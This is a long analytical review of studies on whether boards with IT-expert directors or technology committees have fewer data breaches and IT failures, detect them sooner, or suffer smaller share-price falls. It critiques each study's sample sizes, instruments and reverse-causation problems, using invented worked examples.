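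If companies appointed IT experts because they feared attacks, those with experts would tend to have more attacks, so the researchers have good reason to reject this kind of reverse causation as an explanation for why they had fewer. Company size is a more likely explanation, because companies with IT-expert directors were slightly smaller than the rest and attackers hit smaller companies less often. Adjusting for size and other traits shrinks the coefficients for phishing and misconfiguration by more than a third.

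The keyword search may also have missed many experts. The industry breakdown implies that among service companies, which include software firms, only about 40 of 4,606 firm-years had an IT-expert director. It is hard to believe that so few directors of such companies had a computing degree. If the search missed most of them, the comparison group also contains many experts.

Education would be a narrow measure even with complete records. In a study described in Harvard Business Review (2026), only one of 239 directors who served on cybersecurity committees at 62 companies had formal education in cybersecurity, and five had completed training or certification. Here, less than 1% of firm-years count as having expertise, far fewer than under measures based on how companies present their directors, such as the one in *Inexpert Supervision*. Meeuwisse also links directors with a cyber background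 to fewer breaches, but a single master's thesis is not conclusive evidence.

### Severity and the supply of experts

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* also reports that breaches were less severe at companies with more IT-expert directors. Its main measure of severity is the logarithm of the number of records exposed, and it assigns a zero to every firm-year without a breach, about 98% of the sample. The measure therefore treats having no breach as having an extremely mild one, so it partly repeats the count of breaches. Measured severity would fall even if experts prevented some breaches but had no effect on the severity of the rest.

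Testing whether experts limit the damage from a breach would require comparing breached companies with each other. This sample has perhaps three breaches at companies with an IT-expert director, too few for that comparison. For all attacks combined, the cost coefficient is positive (1.18, p = 0.23), although the abstract also mentions lower financial costs. Costs were significantly lower only for particular types of attack, and the companies with experts probably had no attacks of some of those types, and therefore no costs from them.

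Like Haislip and colleagues, the researchers also use a Heckman model to try to correct for the fact that experts don't join boards at random. To predict which companies will have an expert, they use an instrument, a variable that affects appointments but is otherwise unrelated to breaches. The instrument is zero until a company's home state adopts a law requiring companies to disclose breaches, after which it equals the number of IT-expert directors at companies based in that state.

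This instrument has several weaknesses. Disclosure laws directly affect how many breaches become public, which is the outcome under study. Most states had such a law before the sample begins in 2010, so for most companies the instrument is just the number of expert directors in the state. That number is probably highest in states with many technology companies, which may attract more attackers.

The count of local IT-expert directors includes the company's own. If the researchers counted only directors of companies in their sample, the whole country had 9 to 17 such directors a year, and the "local supply" for many companies with an expert would be largely that one person. The correction term in the second stage was not significant. The researchers take this as a sign that selection did not drive their results, but a poor instrument could also make the term insignificant.

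### Adding experts after an attack

The manuscript's most appealing claim is that companies learn from attacks. The researchers find that boards add IT experts after an attack, and that companies whose boards do so later suffer fewer attacks. They describe this as a feedback loop in which a failure leads to better oversight.

The association between attacks and later increases in IT-expert directors, the first half of the loop, is statistically significant over two and three years but tiny. Each attack is associated with an increase of about 0.001 IT-expert directors, or one for every thousand attacks. The sample contains 428 attacks, so this amounts to less than one additional appointment in total. A coefficient this small could arise even if no attacked company appointed an expert, as long as a few of the other companies lost one.

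In the second half, each expert added over the previous three years is associated with 0.012 fewer attacks a year, against an average of 0.019. Again, few companies can have added one. Even 60 firm-years after an appointment would produce only about one attack at the average rate, so seeing none would be unremarkable.

The pattern by type of attack also conflicts with the manuscript's earlier results. In those results, the share of experts on the board had no relationship with malware or with the total number of attacks, but adding experts is associated with fewer of both. Misconfiguration was one of the three types that experts seemed to prevent, but adding experts has no significant relationship with it. If IT-expert directors reduced attacks mainly by making employees more careful, malware should not be the type that falls most consistently when they join the board.

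The second analysis includes every company that added an expert, whether or not it had suffered an attack. The researchers adjust for the number of past attacks, but they don't test whether the companies that added experts in response to an attack were the ones that later improved.

### Earlier work on board structure

Hsu and Wang (2014), in *Exploring the Association between Board Structure and Information Security Breaches*, tested directors' IT backgrounds a decade earlier, as a supplement to their study of board size, age and tenure. They found that neither an IT background nor IT experience had a significant effect on breaches. But they had this information only for 2008 and 2009, with many gaps, which left 823 observations. At the paper's overall breach rate of about 0.9%, only around seven of those would involve a breach, fewer than the model's twelve coefficients.

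The coefficient for IT background is −63, and one of the related coefficients is −153. In a logistic regression, a coefficient of −63 would reduce the odds of a breach to practically nothing. Coefficients this large often appear when a group in the data has no breaches, because no finite coefficient can fit a rate of zero. The standard error is then huge, and the effect is not statistically significant. The data in the 2025 manuscript probably had a similar gap, but its linear regressions gave a moderate coefficient with a tiny standard error. Both studies may have had too few expert directors to measure the effect of expertise, even though one seems to show that it doesn't matter and the other that it matters a great deal.

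Hsu and Wang's main analysis covers S&P 1500 companies from 1997 to 2009 and uses breaches reported in newspapers and on technology news sites. They conclude that breaches are less likely at companies with larger boards, older and longer-serving directors, and a wider mix of ages. They report that breaches are more likely where more directors are independent of the company and where directors' lengths of service vary more. They argue that security depends on inside knowledge of the company, which outside directors lack.

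*The Impact of Board Structure on Information Security Breaches* (Wang and Hsu, 2010), an earlier version of the same research, reached the opposite conclusion on two of these points. Using S&P 1500 data from 1996 to 2008, it found more breaches at companies with larger boards and fewer where directors' lengths of service varied more. The two papers organize the data differently. The first averages each company's traits over the whole period, giving one observation per company, while the second has one for each executive in each year.

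The disagreement about board size is partly an error of interpretation. The 2014 paper's main coefficient for board size is −0.702, but the model also lets the effect of board size depend on the directors' ages. The −0.702 therefore applies to a board whose directors have an average age of zero. For a board with the sample's average age (52.3) and average mix of ages (0.09), the effect is

−0.702 + 0.013 × 52.3 + 0.851 × 0.09 ≈ +0.05

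This is slightly positive, which is consistent with the paper's simpler model, where the estimate is 0.055 and not significant. So the 2014 data don't show that larger boards have fewer breaches. The results for length of service do conflict, since the sign differs even in the simpler model.

There is also reason to doubt the finding about independent directors. They make up 17% of the average board in Hsu and Wang's data but 84% in the 2025 manuscript. The studies cover different years, but a gap that large suggests a mistake in how the older study measured or labeled independence. Counting each executive separately also repeats the same company's breach many times, which can make results look more certain than they are. When Hsu and Wang added controls for each company and each executive, the model as a whole was no longer significant, although they report similar results with company controls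 alone.

### Chief executives with IT backgrounds

Executives with IT backgrounds are easier to study than IT-expert directors because researchers have found more of them. Haislip and colleagues (2017) counted executives as IT experts if they had a degree in computer science, electrical engineering or information systems, or had held a job such as CIO, CTO or IT consultant. By that definition, 676 firm-years had an IT-expert chief executive and 554 had an IT-expert chief financial officer.

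The odds of a reported breach were about 1.7 times as high with an IT-expert chief executive (p = 0.060) and less than half as high with an IT-expert chief financial officer (p = 0.072). The paper's explanation for the difference is that chief executives set the tone for monitoring, while chief financial officers put preventive controls in place. Having a CIO was not associated with the odds of a reported breach (p = 0.99).

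*The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* (2021), by the same researchers, extends the period from 2013 to 2017. This time, IT expertise in chief executives was associated with fewer breaches. The result for chief financial officers was in the same direction as before and was clearest for breaches that involved employees' information or that outsiders caused. Having a CIO in the top management team, which had made no difference before, was now associated with fewer breaches of every type examined.

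Chance may explain much of the reversal. The 2017 paper's percentages imply that about 12 breaches occurred under IT-expert chief executives, when the average rate would have produced nine. A surplus of three or more would occur by chance about one time in five. About four breaches occurred under IT-expert chief financial officers, compared with an expected seven. The 2017 paper's results were stronger after adjusting for company size and other traits, but its estimates still depended on a handful of cases, so four more years of data could easily change them.

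The association itself may also have changed over time. If many companies were poor at noticing intruders in the early years, a chief executive who understood IT might have raised the number of reported breaches by uncovering them. As other companies got better at detecting breaches, the same executive's effect on prevention would become easier to see. The researchers could test this by estimating the association separately for the years before and after 2013. If companies with such executives still had more breaches in the early years and many fewer in the later years, that would support this explanation. If the early association disappeared with the newer data and methods, chance or a change in the sample would be more likely.

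The sample may well have changed. The 2017 paper describes two samples. Its introduction refers to 265 companies breached from 2005 to 2014, each matched with a similar company that had no breach, but its results come from the 127 breaches in the larger set of firm-years that ends in 2013. The 2021 study reports that its findings also hold in a matched sample. Three breaches can change the direction of a result, so it matters a great deal which companies are included and which breaches are dropped for lack of financial data.

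Timing is another possibility. If a company hires a chief executive because its systems are in trouble, the new executive, like a new committee, may inherit undiscovered intrusions, and any benefit comes later. A study that follows companies for longer would include more of those later years.

The 2021 results deserve more weight than the 2017 ones because they cover more years and hold up under a second method. They still provide little evidence about outside directors. A chief executive usually sits on the board but also runs the company, and can replace a failing security chief or pay for a new system without waiting for the next board meeting. The finding about CIOs is the easiest to explain, since a CIO manages the systems that attackers target.

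## How quickly breaches are found and how investors react

A board that can't prevent a breach may still limit the harm by helping the company find the intruder sooner. Audit Analytics' *Trends in Cybersecurity* (2020) found that listed companies that had disclosed breaches since 2011 took an average of 108 days to discover a breach and another 49 days to disclose it. An intruder can keep copying data until the company notices, so finding breaches even a few weeks earlier could spare many customers.

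### Time to discovery

Xu, Liu and Li (2023), in *Identifying Data Breaches Timely*, studied public companies that suffered data breaches between 2010 and 2021. They found that companies with a technology committee identified the breach sooner than companies without one. This is more direct evidence of better detection than the breach counts. But they call the results preliminary, and they left for later work the question of whether companies with committees also differ in other ways. No fuller version seems to have followed.

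Like the breach counts, their sample includes only breaches that came to light, so the worst failures of detection are missing from the data. Suppose, with invented figures, that two groups of companies each suffer ten loud breaches, such as ransomware attacks in which the criminals announce themselves, and ten quiet ones:

| | Loud breaches found, after 5 days each | Quiet breaches found, after 200 days each | Average recorded time |
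|---|---|---|---|
| Without a committee | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 61 days |
| With a committee | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 92 days |

The committees double the number of quiet intrusions that companies find, which makes detection seem a month slower. This bias is realistic, because Haislip and colleagues believe that companies with committees detect and report more breaches. Xu and colleagues still found faster detection, so the bias would make the true benefit larger than the one they measured.

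Other biases could make committees appear to help when they don't. In *Timing and Scale of U.S. Data Breaches*, Jia, Pan and Shan analyzed 19,255 incidents from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and found that companies took about 79 days longer to report breaches by insiders than breaches by outsiders. Higgs and colleagues found that the extra breaches at companies with committees are mainly outside attacks. If outsiders caused 80% of breaches at companies with committees and 60% elsewhere, that difference alone would make companies with committees report breaches about 16 days sooner on average. Jia and colleagues measured delays in reporting, but a similar gap in discovery times would bias comparisons of how quickly companies find breaches in the same way. A fair test would compare breaches of the same type.

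Reported breach dates may be wrong. Commercial databases such as Audit Analytics' *Cybersecurity* list when each breach began, when the company discovered it and when it told the public, but outsiders usually have to take the company's word for the discovery date. State laws require prompt notice, so a company that has delayed has a reason to claim it found the breach later than it did. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* describes research on how far such notices can be trusted, because companies may manipulate details to postpone disclosure. Reporting a discovery date that is too late makes a company look slower to detect the breach and quicker to disclose it. If companies with technology committees report more honest dates, they will seem to detect breaches faster even if they don't.

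### Containment, recovery and disclosure

After discovering a breach, a company still has to shut the intruder out, restore its systems and notify the people affected. Researchers have not shown that IT-expert directors or technology committees speed up containment or recovery. They have studied disclosure more closely, but a company that announces a breach promptly may still take a long time to repair the damage.

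Listed US companies announce important events to investors on a form called an 8-K. *The Influences of CEO IT Expertise and Board-Level Technology Committees* found that companies with a technology committee file these forms a day sooner than others, even when the events are complicated or surprising. Companies whose chief executive is an IT expert file half a day sooner. Most 8-Ks have nothing to do with breaches, so these results may reflect better information systems or more efficient paperwork.

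In *The Role of Audit Committee Cyber Risk Oversight in Data Breach Disclosure*, Bai found that companies that had made the audit committee responsible for cyber risk were more likely to disclose a breach in their SEC filings, and to do so sooner. They also received fewer letters from the SEC asking about breaches. Since audit committees consist mostly of people who understand accounts, clearly assigning responsibility may matter more here than technical knowledge.

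Gao (2023), in *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, reached a less favorable conclusion. Among 725 breached companies followed from 2008 to 2020, those whose boards had more "cybersecurity intensity" tended to notify the SEC of breaches more slowly. Gao's explanation is that such boards demand more information before a notice goes out. But "cybersecurity intensity" here is a count of independent directors' ties to directors of previously breached companies, through a shared employer, university or club. Like the board ties that Li and colleagues studied, these connections are not the same as personal expertise.

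Gao measures the time from when another public source reports the breach, so the result does not reflect how quickly companies detect breaches. The study uses a survival model, which analyzes the time until an event and treats a company that has not filed as still waiting to file. Gao found only 94 breach notices on Form 8-K, so most of the companies never filed one, and "slower" often means that a company did not file at all.

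The finding also appears to depend on very few cases. The score for board ties has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.38, which suggests that only about 100 to 200 of the 17,020 company-quarters had any ties. At the overall filing rate, we would expect about one notice in those quarters, so finding none would be unremarkable. The coefficient for board ties, −12.1, implies that raising the score by one point makes a company about 180,000 times slower to file. The likely explanation for such an implausible number is a group with no events, as with Hsu and Wang's coefficients for directors' IT backgrounds.

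Better data may come from the incident reports that the SEC has required since December 18, 2023, but there are few so far. The law firm Debevoise (2025) counted 26 companies that had reported an incident under the new Form 8-K item by February 2025. If 12% of them had a cyber-expert director, as Vallone and Frimpong found for the S&P 500, that would be about three companies. Researchers would also have to identify those directors themselves, because the SEC dropped its plan to make companies name them. Digital Directors Network, a group that promotes technology expertise on boards, has petitioned the SEC to revive that plan.

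Even a large number of these reports would provide little evidence of how fast companies respond. The four-day deadline starts when a company decides that an incident is material, not when it discovers the incident, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements*. A company could therefore take two months to make that decision and still file on time. For now, the claim that technology expertise on boards speeds up the response to a breach rests only on evidence about detection, mainly the preliminary result from Xu and colleagues.

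### How an event study works

Some researchers use share prices to estimate the damage from a breach. An event study asks how far a company's shares moved when investors heard the news, after removing the part of the move that the general market explains:

abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market

A share's predicted return is based on how it has moved with the market in the past. If it has tended to move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, its predicted return is 1.2 times the market's return, plus a small constant. Kamiya and colleagues estimated this relationship for each company over 220 trading days ending 61 days before the announcement, which kept the attack out of the estimate. They then added up the abnormal returns from the day before the announcement to the day after it.

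Here is an invented example, with a constant of zero:

| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.4% | −0.2% |
| Announcement | −2.0% | −2.4% | −4.4% | −2.0% |
| Day after | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.4% | +0.2% |
| Total | −2.0% | −2.4% | −4.4% | −2.0% |

The shares fell by 4.4%, but market movements accounted for 2.4 percentage points of that. If the company was worth $10 billion, the remaining 2.0% is a loss of $200 million.

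Kamiya and colleagues applied this method to 113 cyberattacks and found an average abnormal return of −0.76%, a loss of about $439 million per company. Shares fell by an average of 1.12% after attacks that exposed customers' financial information, such as card or social security numbers, and rose slightly after other attacks.

One company's abnormal return is weak evidence of a breach's effect, because shares also move for reasons unrelated to the market or the breach. If those other reasons typically move a share by 2% a day, they move it by about 3.5% over three days (2% × √3), which is more than the loss in the example. Averaging over 113 companies reduces this noise to about 0.3 percentage points, but averaging over five leaves about 1.5 points, twice the average effect of an attack. The size of the smaller group therefore limits how reliable a comparison between companies with and without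 technology committees can be.

### A softer fall and a sharper one

Higgs and colleagues measured abnormal returns of this kind and found that share prices fell less after outside attacks on companies with a technology committee. This fits the idea that the committee reassures investors. They probably had few such cases, since only five breaches in the overlapping sample of Haislip and colleagues occurred at companies with a committee.

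Kamiya and colleagues found a related effect in the same direction. When a company's filings did not explicitly say that the full board or one of its committees monitored the company's risks, the abnormal return on news of an attack was 6 percentage points worse. That difference is about eight times the average fall of 0.76%, which suggests that few companies lacked such oversight. If half of them had lacked it, the other half would have had to gain about 2% on news of their own attack to produce that average. The estimate probably depends on a handful of companies, and it concerns attention to risk in general rather than technical knowledge.

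Benaroch and Fink (2021), in *No Rose without a thorn*, found the opposite of Higgs and colleagues. They examined 107 operational IT failures (failures of systems already in use) at US public companies and found that share prices fell more when the board had more IT competence. They argue that investors expect such boards to oversee IT well and so pay more for the shares. In their view, a failure shows investors that they expected too much, so the share price loses that premium in addition to falling because of the cost of the failure itself.

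The two results may differ because they concern different kinds of events. A company that is hacked can blame the hackers, and investors may believe that even good oversight would not have stopped a determined attacker. When a company's own systems break down, there may be nobody else to blame, so the failure reflects worse on a board that was supposed to understand those systems.

The studies also measure different things. Outsiders can see whether a board has a technology committee, but the committee may contain no technologists, whereas board IT competence describes the directors themselves. Investors might take a committee as proof that someone has prepared for an attack, and a director's IT background as assurance that the systems will work.

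Changing expectations are another possible explanation. Higgs and colleagues studied breaches from 2005 to 2014, and most of that period came before the large thefts of card data from Target and Home Depot led boards to give IT risk more attention. A technology committee may have impressed investors more when few people expected companies to have one. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to apply both measures of expertise to both kinds of failure in the same years.

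The two results don't even require investors to reason differently. Suppose that companies with poor IT oversight have failures three times as often as companies with good oversight. Investors can't observe the quality of oversight, so they start with an estimate, *p*, of the chance that it is good. After a failure, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the revised chance:

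revised chance = *p* ÷ (*p* + 3 × (1 − *p*))

| Chance of good oversight before the failure | Chance after the failure | Loss of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12.5% | 17.5 points |
| 60% | 33% | 27 points |
| 90% | 75% | 15 points |

If the share price falls in line with confidence, a company whose board inspires moderate trust loses more than one whose board inspires little. But a company whose board inspires great trust loses least, because investors blame the failure on bad luck. Directors' IT backgrounds could raise investors' trust from little to moderate, and a technology committee could raise it from little to great. This only shows that both findings could be true, since nobody has measured what investors believed beforehand.

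Benaroch's later study of 264 cyber failures, including breaches, attacks and accidents, supports part of this account (*Cyber Failures and IT Capability Reputation*, 2024). Companies lost market value in proportion to how severe a weakness the failure revealed, so investors seem to revise their opinion of how well a company runs its IT. But the pattern also held for companies without a strong reputation for IT, so a company's value can fall sharply even when investors did not have high expectations of its IT.

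### Share prices and actual damage

In the table of investors' beliefs, the failure could cost every company the same amount, and share prices would still fall by different amounts because investors started with different opinions. A smaller fall after a breach therefore doesn't show that a technology committee limited the damage, and the larger fall in *No Rose without a thorn* doesn't show that competent boards made it worse.

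Differences in which failures become public could also produce both results. Suppose every company has one serious breach, which lowers its share price by 3%, and one minor breach, which has no effect on the price. If companies without a committee notice only the serious breach, while companies with a committee find and report both, the average fall is 3% without a committee and 1.5% with one, although the damage is identical. If competent boards prevent minor operational failures, investors react only to the serious ones, so the average fall at those companies would be sharper. Benaroch and Fink did address the fact that companies choose their directors, but that is a separate problem from how failures enter the sample.

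Investors also react to how a company presents a failure. *The use of impression management strategies to manage stock market reactions*, an event study of 214 IT failures, found that choosing the right public response saved over $212 million in market value on average. An expert director who helped management explain an outage well could therefore reduce the fall in the share price, even if systems were restored no sooner.

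Price moves around an announcement can also be far from the eventual cost, which investors can only guess at that point. Target's shares fell by almost 2.2% on the day it disclosed its 2013 breach, a loss of about $890 million in market value. According to Kamiya and colleagues, the company later reported $292 million in expenses related to the breach, but its operating profit in the following year was $1.59 billion lower than in the year before. Some of that decline may have had other causes.

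Longer periods include more of the consequences but also more unrelated news. NACD's *What Directors Can Learn From Cyber Incident Disclosures* looked at 34 companies a month after they reported an incident and found that 56% of the share prices were still below their earlier level. That is 19 companies, compared with an expected 17 if rises and falls were equally likely, and the figures aren't adjusted for market movements. NACD suggests that prices in those weeks depend partly on how much cyber expertise investors see in management and the board, but it doesn't compare companies by perceived expertise. Mishra (2026), of the investor-services company ISS STOXX, notes that the depth and duration of the losses are less well understood than the immediate drop.

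To test whether experts limit the damage, researchers could compare similar failures at companies with and without them, using outcomes such as hours of downtime, records lost, repair costs and lost customers. The 2025 manuscript on directors' IT degrees tried this with records and costs, but had too few breaches at companies with experts. Some of these outcomes can be measured. Kamiya and colleagues found that after attacks that exposed financial information, sales growth fell by 3.4 percentage points at large companies and by 5.4 points at retailers.

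## IT outages, weak controls and boards that add experts afterwards

Breach counts leave out failures in which nobody steals anything, such as a day-long crash of a bank's payment system or a faulty update that charges customers twice. In *Linking Operational IT Failures to IT Control Weaknesses*, Benaroch and Chernobai (2015) class these, along with breaches, as operational IT failures, which compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or of the systems that handle it. A hacker who copies customer records breaches their confidentiality, the double charge is a loss of integrity, and the crash is a loss of availability.

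They found 212 such failures at listed US financial companies between 1985 and 2011, using a commercial database that draws on court decisions, company filings and news reports. Only 86 were losses of confidentiality, so a study of data breaches would have missed about 60% of the total. One of the researchers and two business students then read a description of each failure and identified the weak controls behind it:

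| Type of failure | Failures | Control weaknesses behind them | Share that concerned security | Other common weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 86 | 112 | 51% | Managing data, supervising outside suppliers |
| Integrity | 95 | 165 | 5% | Testing and installing changes, maintaining software |
| Availability | 31 | 54 | 15% | Keeping services running, testing and installing changes |

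Boards may therefore need directors with different expertise for different kinds of failure. A former CISO knows the controls that fail when data leaks, but a former CIO who has overseen software releases may be more useful on crashes and corrupted records. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred the weaknesses from accounts of the failures. They also had no data on companies that had the same weaknesses but no failure.

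Studies of company accounts use a different measure of poor IT, the material weaknesses that US listed companies must disclose. A material weakness is a flaw in controls over financial reporting serious enough that a large error in the accounts could go undetected. If a retailer's programmers can alter the live sales ledger without approval, that is probably a material weakness, even if none of them has ever done it. A day-long crash of the retailer's website is not one, as long as the accounts remain reliable.

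Companies have to look for these flaws every year. As Masli et al. (2016) describe in *IT-Related Deficiencies and CEO/CFO Turnover*, management follows transactions through the company's systems, tests the key controls and publishes its assessment in the annual report. At larger companies, the outside auditor tests the controls too.

### IT experts on the audit committee

Ashraf, Michas and Russomanno (2020), in *The impact of audit committee information technology expertise*, found that companies with an IT expert on the audit committee were less likely to report an IT-related material weakness, a category that made up 55% of all reported material weaknesses. These companies were also less likely to make a material restatement (a large correction to published accounts), and they announced their earnings sooner.

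The yearly testing makes this outcome less vulnerable to the detection problem than a breach count, since an intruder can stay hidden if nobody looks. But someone still has to find the flaw, and management and the auditor have to judge it material. An IT expert who asks harder questions should turn up more flaws and so raise the count. Ashraf and colleagues found fewer, so this bias would make the true improvement larger than they measured.

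The judgment about which flaws are material could bias the result in the experts' favor. A director who understands the system might persuade the auditor that a flaw is minor, and companies don't have to publish minor flaws. The restatement result reduces this concern, because companies that dismissed real weaknesses would probably have to correct their accounts more often later. Earnings dates avoid both the judgment and the selective disclosure, since every company's date is public, but announcing results sooner is very different from preventing an outage.

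Material weaknesses are more common than reported breaches, so researchers have more cases to study. In the sample that Klein and colleagues used to study the GDPR, about 4% of companies reported a material weakness in a year, and 11.3% of the 2,093 companies had a cyber or IT expert on the audit committee. Assuming that 55% of the weaknesses were IT-related and that experts made no difference, we would expect very roughly 50 IT-related weaknesses at companies with an expert over ten years. By comparison, several of the results on breaches depend on five cases or fewer.

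The obvious objection is that well-run companies may both attract IT experts and have good controls. Ashraf and colleagues addressed this in several ways:

- They adjusted for other signs of how good a company's IT was.
- They used entropy balancing, which gives more weight to those companies without an expert that resemble companies with one, until the two groups match on average.
- They repeated the analysis using only companies with high-quality IT overall, and the findings held.
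- They used firm fixed effects and a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change at companies whose expertise changed with the change at other companies over the same period.
- They ran a falsification test, which looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one.

They say the fixed effects, the difference-in-differences analysis and the falsification test "largely" support their conclusion. The subsample of companies with high-quality IT is the most direct answer to the objection, because good systems alone can't easily explain a difference between companies that all have them.

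This evidence is stronger than that from the studies of directors and breaches, but it concerns financial reporting. It probably applies best to integrity failures. Auditors check how companies test and install changes to their accounting software, and weak controls over software changes were behind many of the integrity failures in Benaroch and Chernobai's sample. The evidence is less relevant to whether a director can help keep hackers out or restore a crashed website.

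### Downtime at European banks

The European Central Bank (ECB) provides more direct evidence on outages. It supervises the largest banks in the euro area and reviews their IT risk self-assessments every year. Its 2020 report found that banks with more IT experts on their boards reported fewer successful cyberattacks and less downtime of critical systems. These banks also rated their own IT risks and controls worse, according to a passage quoted in Risk Academy's *All banks can learn lessons from ECB ICT risk survey*. FinTech Futures' *Banks with IT-savvy board are hit less by cyberattacks and downtime* adds that banks with two or fewer such directors had the most cyber incidents.

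Banks with technology experts on their boards reported worse controls but fewer incidents. If the experts only made banks more candid, we would expect these banks to report more incidents too. The lower number suggests that they had fewer incidents or that their boards judge risks harshly but not incidents.

Still, the banks reported these figures themselves, knowing that their supervisor would read them. The ECB said in 2023 that it would follow up with the few banks that had no IT expert on the board when assessing their directors' suitability. Banks therefore have a reason to present their directors as experts and their systems as reliable. Banks with more experts also reported spending more on IT innovation, so newer systems may explain the shorter downtime. A comparison between banks also cannot show whether the experts joined before the systems became reliable.

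### Boards that change after a failure

Benaroch and Chernobai (2017) reversed the question and asked what IT failures do to boards. In *Operational IT Failures, IT Value Destruction, and Board-Level IT Governance Changes*, they followed listed US financial companies after 110 operational IT failures. They looked for four changes:

- a larger share of independent directors with IT experience
- a larger share of executive directors (managers who also sit on the board) with IT experience
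- the departure of a CIO who sat on the board
- the creation of a board IT committee

Boards raised their IT competence after a failure, more so where the share price had fallen further. But the changes occurred only among executives, and boards did not bring in more outside experts or create IT committees. The IT experience of executive directors increased, and CIOs on the board were more likely to leave, though less so at companies that relied heavily on IT.

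A CIO's departure may not improve the board, which loses its best-informed member and gains competence only if the successor is better. *The strategic role of CIOs in IT controls*, a study of 890 companies, found that CIOs may be no more likely to leave after their company discloses an IT control weakness. However, the study covers CIOs in general, few of whom sit on boards, and a disclosed weakness is usually less embarrassing than a public failure.

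The link with share prices has two plausible explanations. In a Syracuse University press release on Newswise, Benaroch and Chernobai describe the changes as a way to show investors that the company takes oversight seriously. That fits the institutional account, in which boards adopt practices that look proper. But boards may also change more because they have more to fix, since Benaroch found in *Cyber Failures and IT Capability Reputation* (2024) that investors react more strongly to failures that reveal severe weaknesses. Benaroch says in the press release that companies that make significant board changes recover faster, but companies with the money and will to replace senior people may have recovered faster anyway.

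Material weaknesses prompt similar changes. In *Repairing organizational legitimacy following information technology (IT) material weaknesses*, Haislip, Masli and colleagues (2016) compared companies that had reported an IT-related weakness with similar companies that had not. Those with a weakness replaced more chief executives, chief financial officers and directors, and hired people with more IT expertise. They also significantly upgraded their IT systems. The researchers linked faster repair of the weakness to new chief financial officers with IT expertise and to upgraded financial reporting systems, but reported no such link for new directors.

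The two studies disagree about directors, possibly because Benaroch and Chernobai studied only financial companies and separated executives from outsiders, while the other study's "directors" may include executives. If failures mainly bring in executives with IT experience, reverse causation is a greater threat to breach studies of chief executives than to those of outside directors.

Some boards instead change a committee's duties. Lankton, Price and Karim (2020) studied audit committee charters. Companies that had suffered a cybersecurity breach or had a technology committee were more likely to spell out the audit committee's role in overseeing IT, according to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*. The link with technology committees suggests that the two committees share IT oversight more often than one replaces the other.

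Rewriting a charter is much easier than replacing a director, so it is weaker evidence that oversight has improved. Charter revisions also make it harder to interpret Bai's finding that companies disclose breaches sooner when the audit committee is responsible for cyber risk. A company that has already had a breach may have both a revised charter and practice at disclosing breaches, so it could disclose the next one sooner even if the charter makes no difference.

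### How helpful experts can appear beside more failures

When failures bring experts in, a simple comparison can make the experts look harmful. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 companies have fragile systems and a 10% chance of a failure each year, while another 1,000 have sturdy systems and a 2% chance. No board has an IT expert at first. Every company that has a failure in the first year then appoints one, and the expert cuts its risk by a quarter. In the second year, we would expect:

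| Second year | Companies | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile, with an expert | 100 | 7.5 | 7.5% |
| Fragile, no expert | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Sturdy, with an expert | 20 | 0.3 | 1.5% |
| Sturdy, no expert | 980 | 19.6 | 2% |
| **All with an expert** | **120** | **7.8** | **6.5%** |
| **All without an expert** | **1,880** | **109.6** | **5.8%** |

Experts reduce failures at both fragile and non-fragile companies. Companies with experts still have more failures overall because 83% of them are fragile, compared with 48% of companies without one.

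Many researchers try to avoid reverse causation by using lagged measures, which record a board's expertise a year or more before the failure. An expert appointed because of a failure, later in the same year, is then not counted as having been on the board when it happened. A lag doesn't help in this example, because the experts already join a year before the failures that the researcher counts. It would work if all 2,000 companies had the same 6% risk, because the failure rate would then be 4.5% with an expert and 6% without. A lag is enough only if companies that failed once are no more likely than others to fail again, after adjusting for size, industry and other measured traits.

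That condition often fails for IT controls. *IT Does Matter*, a review of the effects of IT-related material weaknesses, concludes that they take longer to fix than other weaknesses and that more restatements follow them. A company may therefore report the same weakness two years in a row and have a new expert on its board in the second. A longer lag would help in such cases, but not when a company's systems are permanently fragile.

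Lags also fail when boards anticipate trouble. A bank that plans to replace its core payment system might recruit a former CIO the year before. If the switch goes badly, the expert will have joined before the failure, even though the risky project explains both the appointment and the failure. A lag also can't correct for intrusions that began before the expert joined but were discovered later.

A better remedy is to compare only companies that have failed before. Suppose a random half of the companies with a first-year failure appointed an expert. Their second-year failure rate would be 6.5% with an expert and 8.7% without, which correctly shows a reduction of a quarter. But real boards don't appoint experts at random. If they make bigger changes after worse failures, as Benaroch and Chernobai's results suggest, the experts will end up at the most troubled companies, and even this comparison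 will understate their benefit.

Comparing a company with its own past can create the opposite error, as when a committee created after a breach gets credit for an improvement that may have happened anyway. This error is especially likely with material weaknesses, because auditors and investors press companies to repair them whether or not the board has an IT expert. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* finds that boards add experts after attacks and that their companies then suffer fewer, but this before-and-after result is open to the same objection.

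Both errors could affect the audit committee findings. Persistent weaknesses should make experts look worse in comparisons between companies, while repairs should make them look better in comparisons over time. Ashraf and colleagues found a benefit in both kinds of comparison, which is encouraging. Excluding every company that appointed its expert soon after a material weakness would be a useful further check.

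### Outside events that change boards

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty with a natural experiment, an outside event that leads some boards to add experts for reasons unrelated to their own systems. A breach at another company could be such an event. *Widely publicized events and the demand for director skills*, a doctoral thesis, examines how boards reacted to the breaches at the retailer Target in 2013 and the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. News of these breaches drew more attention to IT risk at companies whose actual risk had not changed.

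Companies became more likely to choose a new director with IT skills after the Target breach, but not after the Equifax breach. The thesis attributes the difference to a shortage of candidates. The IT-skilled directors who joined boards after Equifax had less experience than earlier recruits, even though companies paid them more. If that trend continued, a yes-or-no measure of expertise would not show the decline in experience. The thesis explains why boards appoint such directors, and a follow-up could test whether companies that appointed one in response to the Target breach later had fewer failures.

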